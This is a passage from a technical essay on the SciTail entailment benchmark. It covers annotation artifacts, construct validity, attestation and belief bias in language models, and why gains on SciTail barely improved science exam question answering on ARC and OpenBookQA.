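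Saxon and colleagues tested whichever text people had written for the dataset, which in their version of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, is the premise. The premise alone gave 63.5%, against a baseline of 33.3%. SciTail's premise-only result is harder to explain, because nobody wrote its premises for a dataset.

### Clues that a partial-input baseline misses

A low score from a partial-input baseline does not prove that a dataset is clean. Feng and colleagues show this with an artificial version of SNLI, in which they add one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The combination determines the label:

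| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so neither text's code word predicts the label by itself. But a model that gets both texts can learn the nine combinations and label every pair correctly without understanding either text.

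Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added just the last noun of the premise, so the extra word let it solve about 15% of the pairs it had missed. For example, the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" is more likely to be a contradiction if the premise ends in "camera", presumably because people in photos tend to smile at cameras.

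Word overlap is a clue of this kind in SciTail, where a model that used little else scored 70.6%. A partial-input baseline can't measure how well overlap predicts the label, because it sees only one of the two texts. Overlap is a less arbitrary clue than a code word, since a sentence that supports an answer will usually share some of its words.

### Do models with both texts use the clues?

A dataset can contain clues that a model doesn't rely on. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had labelled incorrectly. Decomposable Attention scored 92.4% on the easy pairs and 69.4% on the hard ones. They take the gap as evidence that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But a model that had learned only fastText's clues would get almost none of the hard pairs right, so Decomposable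 Attention seems to have used the premise a good deal too.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They chose SNLI pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly, most of which probably contained clues, and rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking an ox through a green field, and in the new one she is sitting on an ox in the Sahara.

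A RoBERTa model given both texts got between 76% and 90% of the edited pairs right for five of the six changes of label. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it got only 42% right. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the model had learned to use the premise despite the clues, and this seems right for most of the pairs. But its average was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. The clues may explain some of that drop, or the edited pairs may be harder.

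Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found a way to test whether a model relies on the hypothesis alone, without rewriting anything by hand. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. The new premise is almost never related to the hypothesis, so the model should change its answer to neutral. If it doesn't, it was probably relying on the hypothesis. They replaced the premise rather than deleting it because a model trained on pairs may behave oddly when half of the input is missing.

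Across ten datasets for four kinds of task, how much models relied on one text depended mainly on the dataset. When GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, got more worked examples, its accuracy on the normal test rose but it became less sensitive to the swap. A model can therefore score higher while relying less on one of the texts. Researchers still test whether clues exist separately from whether models use them. For example, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of how models judge the mistakes of AI agents, uses partial-input tests to find clues and separate edits to see whether the judges follow them.

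Neither Srikanth and Rudinger nor Elazar and colleagues included SciTail, where the swap would have to go the other way. Researchers could keep a premise that a model had labelled as entailment and pair it with the hypothesis from a different question, preferably one that shares many of its words, so that the model couldn't use low overlap to identify the new pair as neutral. People would need to check that the new pairs were neutral. A model that kept predicting "entailment" would be relying on the premise or on the shared words.

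## What does a score on such a benchmark measure?

Suppose a model scores 90% on SciTail by comparing the two texts rather than relying on these clues. It has clearly learned something, but the score is meant to measure a more specific ability. Khot and colleagues write that SciTail "captures what a good textual QA system needs to be able to infer".

Whether a score justifies a claim like this is a question of construct validity. A benchmark has high construct validity if its scores are good evidence for claims about the ability its makers meant it to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl used it in 1955 for tests of things nobody can measure directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues apply it to language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025).

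A driving test can illustrate several parts of construct validity. Content validity requires that the test cover motorways and reversing as well as quiet streets. Ecological validity requires that it take place on real roads or something close to them. Predictive validity requires that people who pass drive well afterwards.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) focuses on two further parts of construct validity. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). SciTail would have poor discriminant validity if its scores mostly reflected how many science facts a model knows.

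Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of validity. Khot and colleagues did at least name an end task and argue that their pairs suit it.

### The case for SciTail

Much of that argument is sound. The questions come from school exams or closely resemble exam questions, and the premises are sentences that a search engine returned for the kind of query a working system had used. By contrast, 28.5% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed consist entirely of tasks constructed for the test.

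SciTail also separates errors in judging whether a text supports an answer from errors in finding that text. A question-answering system's final score combines the two. Khot and colleagues point out that such systems often cannot determine whether their text collection contains any support for the answer.

Entailment also suits multiple-choice science questions better than SQuAD's format, where a system marks the answer in a passage. The answer "through a system of tubes" may not appear word for word on any web page, but a sentence about "thin, hollow tubes" can still support it.

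A SciTail score is weaker evidence about question answering than all this suggests, because the pairs aren't a fair sample of the judgments that a question-answering system has to make. Khot and colleagues selected them by several rules, each of which had a sensible purpose but also removed or held constant something that matters when a system is used.

### What the selection leaves out

Partial support is the largest category missing from the dataset. Of the sentences judged for the questions that stayed in the dataset, 56% were excluded because they gave only partial support or because workers disagreed. The remaining pairs show either clear support or no relation.

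A question-answering system also has to handle sentences that support only part of a hypothesis, and these can be very useful. For example, the sentence about the sun and other stars being plasma only partly supports its hypothesis, but it would be enough to pick "plasma" from a list of four materials. A good system should give this sentence more weight than an unrelated one and less than a complete explanation. SciTail has no pairs that test whether a model does this.

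The agreement rule removes disputed cases, which makes the labels more reliable and probably the task easier. Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023) of the Allen Institute for AI also chose to favor items on which workers agreed when they built BaRDa, a later reasoning test. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged 87.1% of all BaRDa's statements correctly, and 91.9% of those that every worker had marked as true. Agreement may not explain the whole gain, since a model that tends to answer "true" would also do better on a set of true statements.

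SciTail's premises are single sentences, so it cannot test whether a model recognises when several sentences together support a hypothesis. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, give an example from ARC, their collection of 7,787 science exam questions. The question asks what will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the correct answer is "competition for food". Clark and colleagues found few sentences that directly connect the response to competition for food. Some sentences describe competition as a threat to a species, and others describe animals reacting to threats with fight or flight, so a reader has to combine one of each to reach the answer.

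Clark, Cowhey and colleagues estimate that their collection of 14 million science sentences mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of ARC's hard questions, but that knowledge is often spread over several sentences. SciTail's rejected questions probably include many that require combining sentences in this way.

The search method also determines which neutral pairs a benchmark contains. SciTail's neutral premises are sentences that a word-matching search engine retrieved but that don't entail the hypothesis, so they share words with it. A search engine that compares meanings would retrieve different neutral premises, perhaps sentences on the right topic that use other words. A model that had learned not to rely on shared words might have little advantage on those pairs.

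Even a question-answering system from the same institute used different premises. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues built the system around entailment models and searched with the same software, but kept only sentences that contained the answer choice. They also removed long or noisy sentences and those with negation, so the mixture the models received in use was somewhat different from the one in the benchmark.

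### The comparison is the wrong way round

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues' system answers a question in four steps:

1. It combines the question with each answer choice to make a statement.
2. It searches for sentences that might support these statements, and keeps the best eight across all the choices.
3. An entailment model scores how well each sentence supports the statement it was retrieved for.
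4. The system returns the choice with the highest single score.

If s(p, h) is the score for premise *p* and hypothesis *h*, the system picks the answer *a* with the highest value of

max over *p* of s(p, h_a)

where h_a is the statement made from answer *a*. The system therefore compares rival hypotheses. SciTail keeps to one correct hypothesis per question and varies the premise, so a model can do well without ever comparing a right answer with a wrong one.

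A model can succeed at one comparison and fail at the other. Suppose that two models give the following scores to the best sentence for each answer about plant stems, and that the sentence for the correct answer supports it.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Through a system of tubes (correct) | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| By using photosynthesis | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Through a chemical called chlorophyll | 0.20 | 0.10 |
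| By converting water to food | 0.10 | 0.05 |

SciTail would include only the pair with the correct answer. With a threshold of 0.5, model A correctly labels that pair as entailment, and model B wrongly labels it neutral. But model A gets the exam question wrong and model B gets it right, because a model's exam answer is the option it scores highest, whether or not that score is above 0.5.

Taking the highest score also means that a single mistake can lead to a wrong answer. If six of the eight sentences belong to wrong answers, and a model has an independent 20% chance of accepting each one by mistake, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The model then chooses the correct answer only if one of that answer's sentences scores higher than every sentence accepted by mistake.

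Khot and colleagues left out pairs with wrong answers, which would have been useful for testing models here. For example, a sentence about photosynthesis in leaves may be true and share several words with the claim that stems transport water through photosynthesis, yet give it no support. A model has to reject such a pair, and SciTail does not test whether it can.

The Allen Institute for AI later collected data of this kind for a different system. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) describes a program that answers questions by building an argument for each option and choosing the option with the best argument. EntailmentBank contained only good arguments for the program to learn from, so the researchers had an early version argue for 3,939 wrong answers, and workers checked 3,673 of the results. One such argument was that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal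 and animals have six legs.

### How often is "entailment" the right label?

A model's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the share of pairs that really are entailments. The filters made this share much higher in SciTail than among all the sentences that workers judged.

Take a model that correctly labels 80% of entailments and 80% of neutral pairs. If *b* is the base rate, the share of its "entailment" labels that are correct is

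precision = 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to 1,000 sentences at each base rate.

| Sentences | Base rate | Entailments found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SciTail's test set | 39.6% | 317 | 121 | 72% |
| All judged sentences for questions with a supporting sentence | 16.6% | 133 | 167 | 44% |
| All judged sentences | 8.7% | 70 | 183 | 28% |

The model's accuracy is 80% in every row, so it does not reflect the change in precision. To keep a precision of 72% at the lowest base rate while still finding 80% of the entailments, the model would have to label about 97% of the non-entailed sentences correctly.

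The calculation assumes that the discarded sentences are no harder than SciTail's neutral pairs. This is doubtful because a sentence with partial support looks more like an entailment than an unrelated sentence does. The true precision could well be lower. The calculation also counts every discarded sentence as a non-entailment, although some had three votes out of five for complete support. Counting those as entailments would raise the precision.

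Including wrong answer options lowers the base rate further. Suppose a system retrieves equally many sentences for each of four options, and no sentence for the three wrong options gives full support. An overall base rate of 8.7% for correct answers then falls to about 2.2% across all four options, and the same model's precision falls to 8%.

This affects strong models less. DeBERTa scored 97.7% on SciTail. If it were equally accurate on both labels, its precision would be about 97% on the test set and 80% at a base rate of 8.7%.

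Precision matters most when a system shows people a sentence as evidence, or has to decide that it has found no answer. A system that only picks the highest-scoring option needs no threshold, so the order of the scores matters more than precision.

### True, or supported by this premise?

Nearly every hypothesis in SciTail states accepted science, whether or not the premise supports it. Stems do transport water through tubes, for example, but an instruction to cut the stems and put them in tubing does not support that claim. A model that has learned the fact must judge the pair without relying on it.

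SciTail does test this up to a point. A model that judged only whether the hypothesis was true would label almost every pair as an entailment, and would score about 39.6% on the test set. A milder confusion could escape notice, though. Imagine a model whose score has two parts:

score = support from the premise + *k* × belief in the hypothesis

On SciTail, belief is high for almost every hypothesis, so the second part adds roughly the same amount to every pair. Training can cancel out this amount by raising the threshold for "entailment", so the model could score very well even if *k* were large.

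The same habit would help in a multiple-choice exam. The correct answer is true and the others are mostly false, so belief alone favours the right choice even when the retrieved sentence is useless. A model could therefore do well on both SciTail and the exam while often failing to detect that a premise supports something it believes to be false. This failure would show up only on examples where the text conflicts with the model's beliefs.

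*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical case in which an employer gives a language model its staff rulebook and lets people ask questions about it. The model may answer with a rule it learned elsewhere, even if that rule isn't in the rulebook.

They tested three large models of the time, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving it a premise. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas, but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not.

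The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to accept the random premise if they had already judged the hypothesis true. GPT-3.5 accepted it in 41% of those cases and in 19% of the others. Some of the acceptances were correct, because about 10% of the random premises in a manual check supported the hypothesis. That doesn't explain why the models accepted the premise so much more often when they had judged the hypothesis true.

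McKenna and colleagues call this tendency attestation bias, because they think the models recall statements attested in their training text. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true reduced acceptance only from 41% to 39% and from 19% to 18%. Changing the names had a much larger effect. "India exports tons of rice" supports "India exports rice", and the inference is just as good if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. But when McKenna and colleagues replaced the original names with other well-known ones, the share of entailments GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92% to 55%.

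The bias can make benchmark scores misleading. McKenna and colleagues divided the pairs into those where the model's judgement of whether the hypothesis was true happened to predict the right label and those where it predicted the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on the first set and 11 on the second. The effect varies a lot with the model and the data. On pairs from the first PASCAL challenge, GPT-3.5 scored 85 and 48, while PaLM scored 87 and 83.

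*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares attestation bias with the clues that a hypothesis-only model uses. In both cases, the hypothesis influences the answer regardless of the premise. But the clues come from how people made the dataset, while attestation bias comes from the model's pretraining text, so cleaning up a benchmark's wording would leave the bias in place.

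### Testing truth and reasoning separately

BaRDa varies the truth of statements and the validity of inferences separately, which SciTail does not. It has 3,000 inferences, mostly from two premises to a hypothesis, and labels whether each statement is true and whether each inference is valid. An inference is valid if a person would reasonably draw the conclusion supposing the premises were true. For example, "a magnet can pick up wooden objects" and "a pencil is made of wood" validly lead to "a magnet can pick up pencils", although that conclusion is false. In another item, the premises are that armour is made of metal and that metal conducts heat, and the conclusion is that armour conducts electricity. All three statements are true, but BaRDa labels the inference invalid.

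Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord asked GPT-4 whether each inference was valid. Its accuracy depended heavily on whether the statements were true.

| | All statements true | At least one statement false |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Valid inference** | 92.1% | 75.2% |
| **Invalid inference** | 42.1% | 90.0% |

GPT-4 accepted 10% of invalid inferences that contained a false statement, but 58% of those whose statements were all true. Its overall accuracy of 79.2% does not show this difference.

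Nearly all of SciTail's pairs belong in the left-hand column, provided the web sentences are accurate. These include its neutral pairs, which correspond to the invalid inferences that GPT-4 handled worst. Almost none of SciTail's pairs belong in the right-hand column, where a model must accept that a premise supports a statement the model considers false.

SciTail's neutral pairs may be easier than GPT-4's 42.1% suggests. Language models wrote BaRDa's invalid inferences while trying to produce valid ones, so many are nearly valid. SciTail's agreement rule removed most such close cases. A model trained on SciTail's pairs can also learn how much support the workers expected.

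Entailer keeps the two judgments separate within a question-answering system. One score estimates whether a statement is true, and another estimates whether the premises support the conclusion. Tafjord and colleagues multiply the scores, so an argument with two premises gets

(belief in premise 1) × (belief in premise 2) × (validity of the inference)

The argument for the six-legged rabbit would score high on validity and very low on the premise that animals have six legs. A single entailment score can't show whether an argument fails because a premise is false or because true premises don't lead to the conclusion.

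### Do newer models still confuse the two?

People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call belief bias. They tend to accept a bad argument if they believe the conclusion and reject a good one if they don't. Researchers usually test for it with syllogisms, which are short arguments. In "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore cars have engines", for example, the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

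*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. It measured bias as the difference in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. The difference was under two percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, all of which were right at least 99% of the time. It was 46.9 points for the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

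However, most of the large gap does not come from belief bias. Poddar and colleagues gave every syllogism a second version with invented words such as "blargs", and counted its conclusion as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 agreement cases are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 conflict cases are. A program that called every syllogism invalid would therefore show a gap of about 52 points. Llama 3.2 called nearly every syllogism invalid, so it recognised only 16% of the valid ones. This tendency alone would produce a gap of about 43 points.

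The result for the strong models is more secure, since a model that makes almost no errors can't have much bias. OpenAI's GPT-5 did about as well in *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), with one wrong decision on 256 syllogisms in ordinary words. Reasoning step by step doesn't always remove the bias from weaker models. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases where the written reasoning simply justified the plausible answer.

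Small models can also be trained to ignore plausibility. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that a fairly small model trained on artificial syllogisms reached 100% accuracy with no measurable bias in three parts of the competition, but only 89% in the part that combined several languages with irrelevant premises. Another entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), used a program to translate each argument into formal logic and a theorem prover to decide whether it was valid, a decision that doesn't depend on whether the statements are plausible.

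Syllogisms are a much cleaner test than retrieved text because their rules exclude all outside knowledge. A typical reader of a SciTail pair may use some, as long as the premise still provides part of the support for the hypothesis. Success on syllogisms therefore doesn't show that a model will correctly judge how much outside knowledge is allowed when the premise is a messy sentence from the web.

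In *Cited but Unused*, a November 2026 study that comes closer to real use, Abbas, Zia and Windridge replaced facts in retrieved passages with false ones, usually by changing a date. They then had language models answer questions from the edited text. Some answers repeated the false facts, while others gave the original facts from the model's memory, even though the edited passages no longer supported them. A DeBERTa model trained on entailment then scored how well the passages supported each answer.

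For one of the language models tested, unsupported answers scored higher on average than supported ones, at 0.33 against 0.21, when DeBERTa checked only the passage that the answer cited. They should have scored lower. You would expect this result if DeBERTa gave higher scores to true answers regardless of the passage, since the unsupported dates were mostly the real ones. The evidence is weak, because there were only 35 unsupported answers and the scores separated the two kinds no better than chance. But DeBERTa should have done better than chance, because the passages cited for the unsupported answers gave different dates.

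## Did better SciTail scores lead to better question answering?

Khot and colleagues expected gains on SciTail to carry over to question answering, but left testing this to future work. Other researchers soon stated this expectation more firmly. Yin and colleagues called SciTail "more directly useful to the end-task" than other datasets, and *Attentive Convolution* (2017) describes a substantial gain on SciTail as "equivalent to a better QA performance".

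A first test came in 2018, when all three creators of SciTail helped build ARC, a collection of science exam questions, and used two entailment models to answer them. The model that scored five points higher on SciTail scored about 1.4 points higher on ARC, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Answering an exam question by entailment

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues made a statement from each answer option, scored it against each retrieved sentence, and chose the option with the highest single score. Khot and colleagues had reworded SciTail's questions by hand, but a program reworded ARC's. It replaced the question word with a blank, dropped phrases such as "of the following", and put each option into the blank. This could produce ungrammatical statements, such as "One many times does Earth rotate on its axis in one day" from "How many times does Earth rotate on its axis in one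 day?"

The system ran one search per option, using the question and that option, but kept only the eight sentences with the highest search scores across all the options. One option could therefore have five sentences and another none.

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues divided the questions into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set using two simple programs. One searched for the question plus each option and picked the option whose best-matching sentence had the highest search score. The other picked the option whose words most often appear near the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set.

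A typical Challenge Set question asks which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but few people write that you can see a mineral's luster, and "mineral" appears more often near the wrong answers "mass" and "hardness". The Challenge Set leaves out "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" because many web pages state that barometers measure air pressure.

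### Five points on SciTail, about one on ARC

The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The last column averages the two ARC scores, weighted by the number of test questions in each set (2,376 Easy and 1,172 Challenge).

| System | SciTail | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | All of ARC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Guessing | – | 25.02 | 25.02 | 25.02 |
| Search engine alone | – | 62.55 | 20.26 | 48.58 |
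| Decomposable Attention | 72.3 | 58.27 | 24.34 | 47.06 |
| DGEM | 77.3 | 58.97 | 27.11 | 48.45 |

DGEM, the model that breaks a hypothesis into parts and relations, labels about 106 more SciTail pairs correctly than Decomposable Attention. On ARC, it scores 0.7 points higher on Easy (about 17 questions) and 2.8 points higher on Challenge (about 32 questions). Both models' Challenge scores are within 2.5 points of guessing, which is the 95% confidence interval that Clark, Cowhey and colleagues give, so the larger gain there is less promising than it looks.

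Over all the questions, DGEM did no better than the search engine alone, and their scores are 0.1 points apart. DGEM read the sentences that a search engine had found and judged whether they supported each answer, while the search engine relied on its own ranking. The search engine beats both entailment models on the Easy Set and loses to both on the Challenge Set, but the way the sets were divided exaggerates both results, because a question that search had answered correctly could not enter the Challenge Set.

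This is weak evidence against Khot and colleagues' expectation, because Clark, Cowhey and colleagues trained both models on an extended version of SciTail, so the models tested on the exam are not exactly the ones that scored 72.3% and 77.3%. The program's garbled statements may also have hurt DGEM more, since it relies on the grammatical structure of the hypothesis. A version of DGEM that used only freely available software to find this structure scored 57.45% on the Easy Set, slightly below Decomposable Attention.

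The Challenge Set is also an odd test of the benefit. For SciTail, Khot and colleagues kept only questions for which a search had found a supporting sentence, whereas the Challenge Set contains questions on which a search of the same 280-gigabyte web crawl had led to the wrong answer. A model could be very good at the judgments in SciTail but seldom have a supporting sentence to recognize on these questions.

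### A change of rule mattered more than a better model

*Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge* (Musa, Wang and colleagues, 2018) adds a third model, a match-LSTM that scored 84% on SciTail, almost seven points more than DGEM. With the same eight-sentence rule and the original questions, it scored 25.12% on the Challenge Set, two points less than DGEM. The three models' SciTail scores span 12 points, but their Challenge Set scores are all close to guessing and put the models in a different order.

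Musa and colleagues then kept the model and changed how the system picked sentences.

| Sentences given to match-LSTM | ARC Challenge |
|---|---:|
| The best 8 across all options | 25.12% |
| The best 2 for each option | 31.61% |
| The best 30 for each option | 31.43% |

Taking two sentences per option usually gives eight in total, the same number as before, yet the score rose by 6.5 points. The original rule compares search scores from different queries, which Elasticsearch advises against in guidance that Musa and colleagues quote. The rule probably works worst on Challenge questions, where the search engine tends to give its highest score to a sentence for a wrong option. If all eight sentences belong to wrong options, even a perfect entailment model has no evidence for the right one.

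The 2018 comparison of Decomposable Attention with DGEM therefore probably understated the value of a better entailment model, at least on the Challenge Set. Match-LSTM beat both models when it used the new rule, but nobody seems to have run the two older models with that rule.

Musa and colleagues' best system also shortened the search queries. From a question about how heat reached the spoon Emily was using to stir a cup of tea, one version of their program kept only "tea heat tea transferred". The best system scored 33.20% on the Challenge Set but only 52.22% on the Easy Set, ten points below the search engine alone. That comes to 45.94% over all of ARC, lower than either of the older entailment models.

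Khot and Sabharwal, two of SciTail's three authors, seem to have reached a similar view. *Repurposing Entailment for Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks* (Trivedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), which they co-wrote, says that the progress of entailment models has "not yet translated to improvements in end tasks" such as question answering. It cites Musa and colleagues' result when it describes the gains on ARC from SciTail-trained models as minor.

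### What taking the maximum does to errors

Choosing the option with the highest single score gives a model many chances to go wrong. With six sentences for wrong options and a 20% error rate, the earlier example gave a 74% chance of accepting at least one by mistake. In general, for an error rate *e*, *n* such sentences and independent errors, the chance is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The table also shows the chance for 90 sentences, which roughly matches the setting in which Musa and colleagues' model used 30 sentences per option.

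| Chance of accepting one unsupporting sentence | At least one of 6 | At least one of 90 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 26% | 99% |
| 2% | 11% | 84% |

A drop from 20% to 10% would be a very large improvement on SciTail, but it would still leave a false alarm on nearly half of the questions. This is one reason a gain of a few points on the benchmark might barely raise exam scores.

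But the calculation overstates the harm to the final answers. A false alarm makes the model answer wrongly only if it scores higher than every sentence for the correct option. If errors were independent, going from 2 to 30 sentences per option should also have lowered scores sharply, but Musa and colleagues' score fell by only 0.2 points. The correct option had more sentences too, which gave it more chances of a high score. A model's errors are probably also correlated, because it compares all the sentences for one option with the same statement. A model that readily classes "Minerals have hardness" as supported will do so for many sentences, so the thirtieth does little further harm.

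### The supporting sentence is often missing

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *KG²*, looked at what the search had actually found. Their system collects up to 20 sentences for each statement, extracts facts from them and joins the facts into one graph, which it compares with a graph of the statement. It scored 31.70% on the Challenge Set. They then sorted a random sample of 100 questions by what stood in the way of an answer:

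- In more than half, a person could not have found the answer from the retrieved sentences.
- In 12, the graphs had lost a key piece of information.
- In 21, the question needed very complex reasoning.
- In 15, the system had what it needed and could have learned to answer.

By subtraction, the first group has 52 questions. Zhang and colleagues estimated that their approach could reach at most 36.25%, which is all 15 learnable questions plus a quarter of the other 85 by guessing. The same arithmetic gives a rough ceiling for a perfect judge of support, one that never misreads a sentence and can combine as many as it likes. It would answer the 48 questions with enough evidence and guess at the rest:

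48 + 0.25 × 52 = 61%

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues had estimated that their corpus mentions relevant knowledge for about 95% of Challenge questions. If both estimates are about right, the search missed much of that knowledge. Searching more text did not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues searched the entire web with Google, chose the option with the most hits, and scored 21.58%.

Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, tested whether better sentences would improve question answering. Their annotators searched the ARC corpus with their own queries, such as "metals are solid at room temperatures", and selected the sentences that helped with a question. Boratko and colleagues gave these sentences to DrQA, a reading-comprehension model that marks an answer in a text, and chose the option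 that overlapped most with the marked words. DrQA got 7 of 47 questions right with ordinary search results and 27 with the sentences the annotators had selected.

That is a gain of 42 points without any change to the model, but some of it comes from the annotators' own reasoning. They could check which option was correct before they searched, and someone who knows the answer will tend to pick sentences that contain it. The 47 questions are presumably also ones for which people had found something useful. Guessing would get about 12 of the 47 right, so the starting score of 7 was unusually low. DrQA is not an entailment model, though an entailment model would depend on the sentences in much the same way.

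Boratko and colleagues also sorted about 200 Challenge questions by the reasoning they require. The largest group, nearly a third, is questions that make little sense without their options, such as "Which item below is not made from a material grown in nature?" DGEM scored 19.8% on this group. Checking each option separately is a poor way to answer such a question, and here the system had also discarded every retrieved sentence that contained a negation. DGEM scored 32.9% on questions that need several facts, which is surprisingly high for a model that reads one sentence at a time. But there were only 19 of these questions, and the annotators agreed very little about which kind of reasoning a question needed.

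### When no single sentence is enough

OpenBookQA tests more directly whether a system can combine facts. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, modelled it on an open-book exam. The book is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts, and each of the roughly 6,000 questions requires one of them together with some common knowledge. For example, the book includes the fact that metals conduct electricity, but the pupil has to know that a suit of armour is made of metal. In experiments that bypassed the search for facts, the researchers found that both the book and the additional facts were valuable.

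A system that takes the highest single score is badly suited to these questions. Neither fact about armour supports the answer alone, so the correct option may get two middling scores and lose to a wrong option with one high score. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a question about where Facebook was launched. Two sentences together support Cambridge, but such a system picks Silicon Valley because a third sentence resembles the statement "Facebook was launched in Silicon Valley".

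The obvious alternative is to join all the sentences into one long premise. That lets the model see both facts, but it also puts the distracting sentence in front of it. Trivedi and colleagues built a system called Multee to avoid both problems. It uses an entailment model, ESIM, in two roles:

1. ESIM compares each sentence *i* with the statement made from an answer option, and its score becomes the sentence's weight, α_i. A distracting sentence should get a low weight.
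2. ESIM also produces a vector for each sentence, h_i, which represents what the sentence contributes to the statement. Multee adds these up as Σ α_i h_i and scores the option from the total.

Multee also combines the sentences at an earlier stage, where ESIM matches individual words. It multiplies the matches in each sentence by that sentence's weight, then rescales them across all the sentences. One word of the statement can then match a word in the first sentence, while another matches a word in the third.

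The table shows accuracy on OpenBookQA's 500 test questions with two kinds of word vectors, GloVe and ELMo. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every context, while ELMo's vectors depend on the surrounding text.

| Method | GloVe | ELMo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest single score | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| All sentences joined | 42.6% | 47.6% |
| Multee | 55.8% | 54.8% |

The 95% interval is 4.3 points either way, so the order of the two simple methods may be due to chance, but Multee's lead of 7 to 13 points is probably real. Leaving out the weights lowered Multee's score from 55.8% to 50.6%. The best single score was also no better than the 50.2% Mihaylov and colleagues had got by matching questions against answers.

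On MultiRC, a reading test whose sentences all come from one paragraph, Multee beat the highest single score by only two to four points on the main measure. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the other sentences in a paragraph rarely point towards a wrong answer. In OpenBookQA, by contrast, the search retrieves as many sentences for each wrong option as for the correct one. This difference fits the idea that sentences retrieved for wrong options cause much of the difficulty.

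Multee also shows that entailment data can help question answering, though the data came from a different kind of benchmark. Trivedi and colleagues first trained ESIM on SNLI and MultiNLI, whose hypotheses people wrote specifically for those datasets, and then trained the whole system on exam questions. Multee scored 42.2% on OpenBookQA without the entailment training, 50.4% with SNLI, and 55.8% with both datasets. They do not report a version trained on SciTail, so it is unknown whether pairs made from science questions would have helped more.

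### What raised the scores

The first large gain on ARC came from a pretrained language model. By November 2018 the leading entry scored 42.32% on the Challenge Set and 68.9% on the Easy Set, or about 60% overall, compared with DGEM's 48%. The leading entry was OpenAI's GPT-1, trained further on reading-comprehension questions from English exams and then on the science questions.

A year later, *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, got 91.6% of the eighth-grade questions right, excluding those with diagrams or written answers. The best system in 2016 had scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade science exam.

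Aristo combines eight programs, including Multee, that each try to answer the question. The two that contribute most to the result, on both ARC's Challenge questions and the school exams, use the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They take retrieved text, the question and one answer option as a single input and give that option a score. During training, each model learns to score the correct option higher than the others.

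Aristo's models take nearly the same input as SciTail models, a retrieved text paired with a question and its answer, but their training signal is different. A SciTail model learns whether a sentence supports a correct answer, while Aristo's models learn which answer is correct, regardless of whether the evidence is in the text, the model's memory or the wording of the options. A RoBERTa model that Clark, Etzioni and colleagues trained on the options alone still got 38% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

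They also examined 30 questions that the RoBERTa program had answered incorrectly.

| Cause | Questions |
|---|---:|
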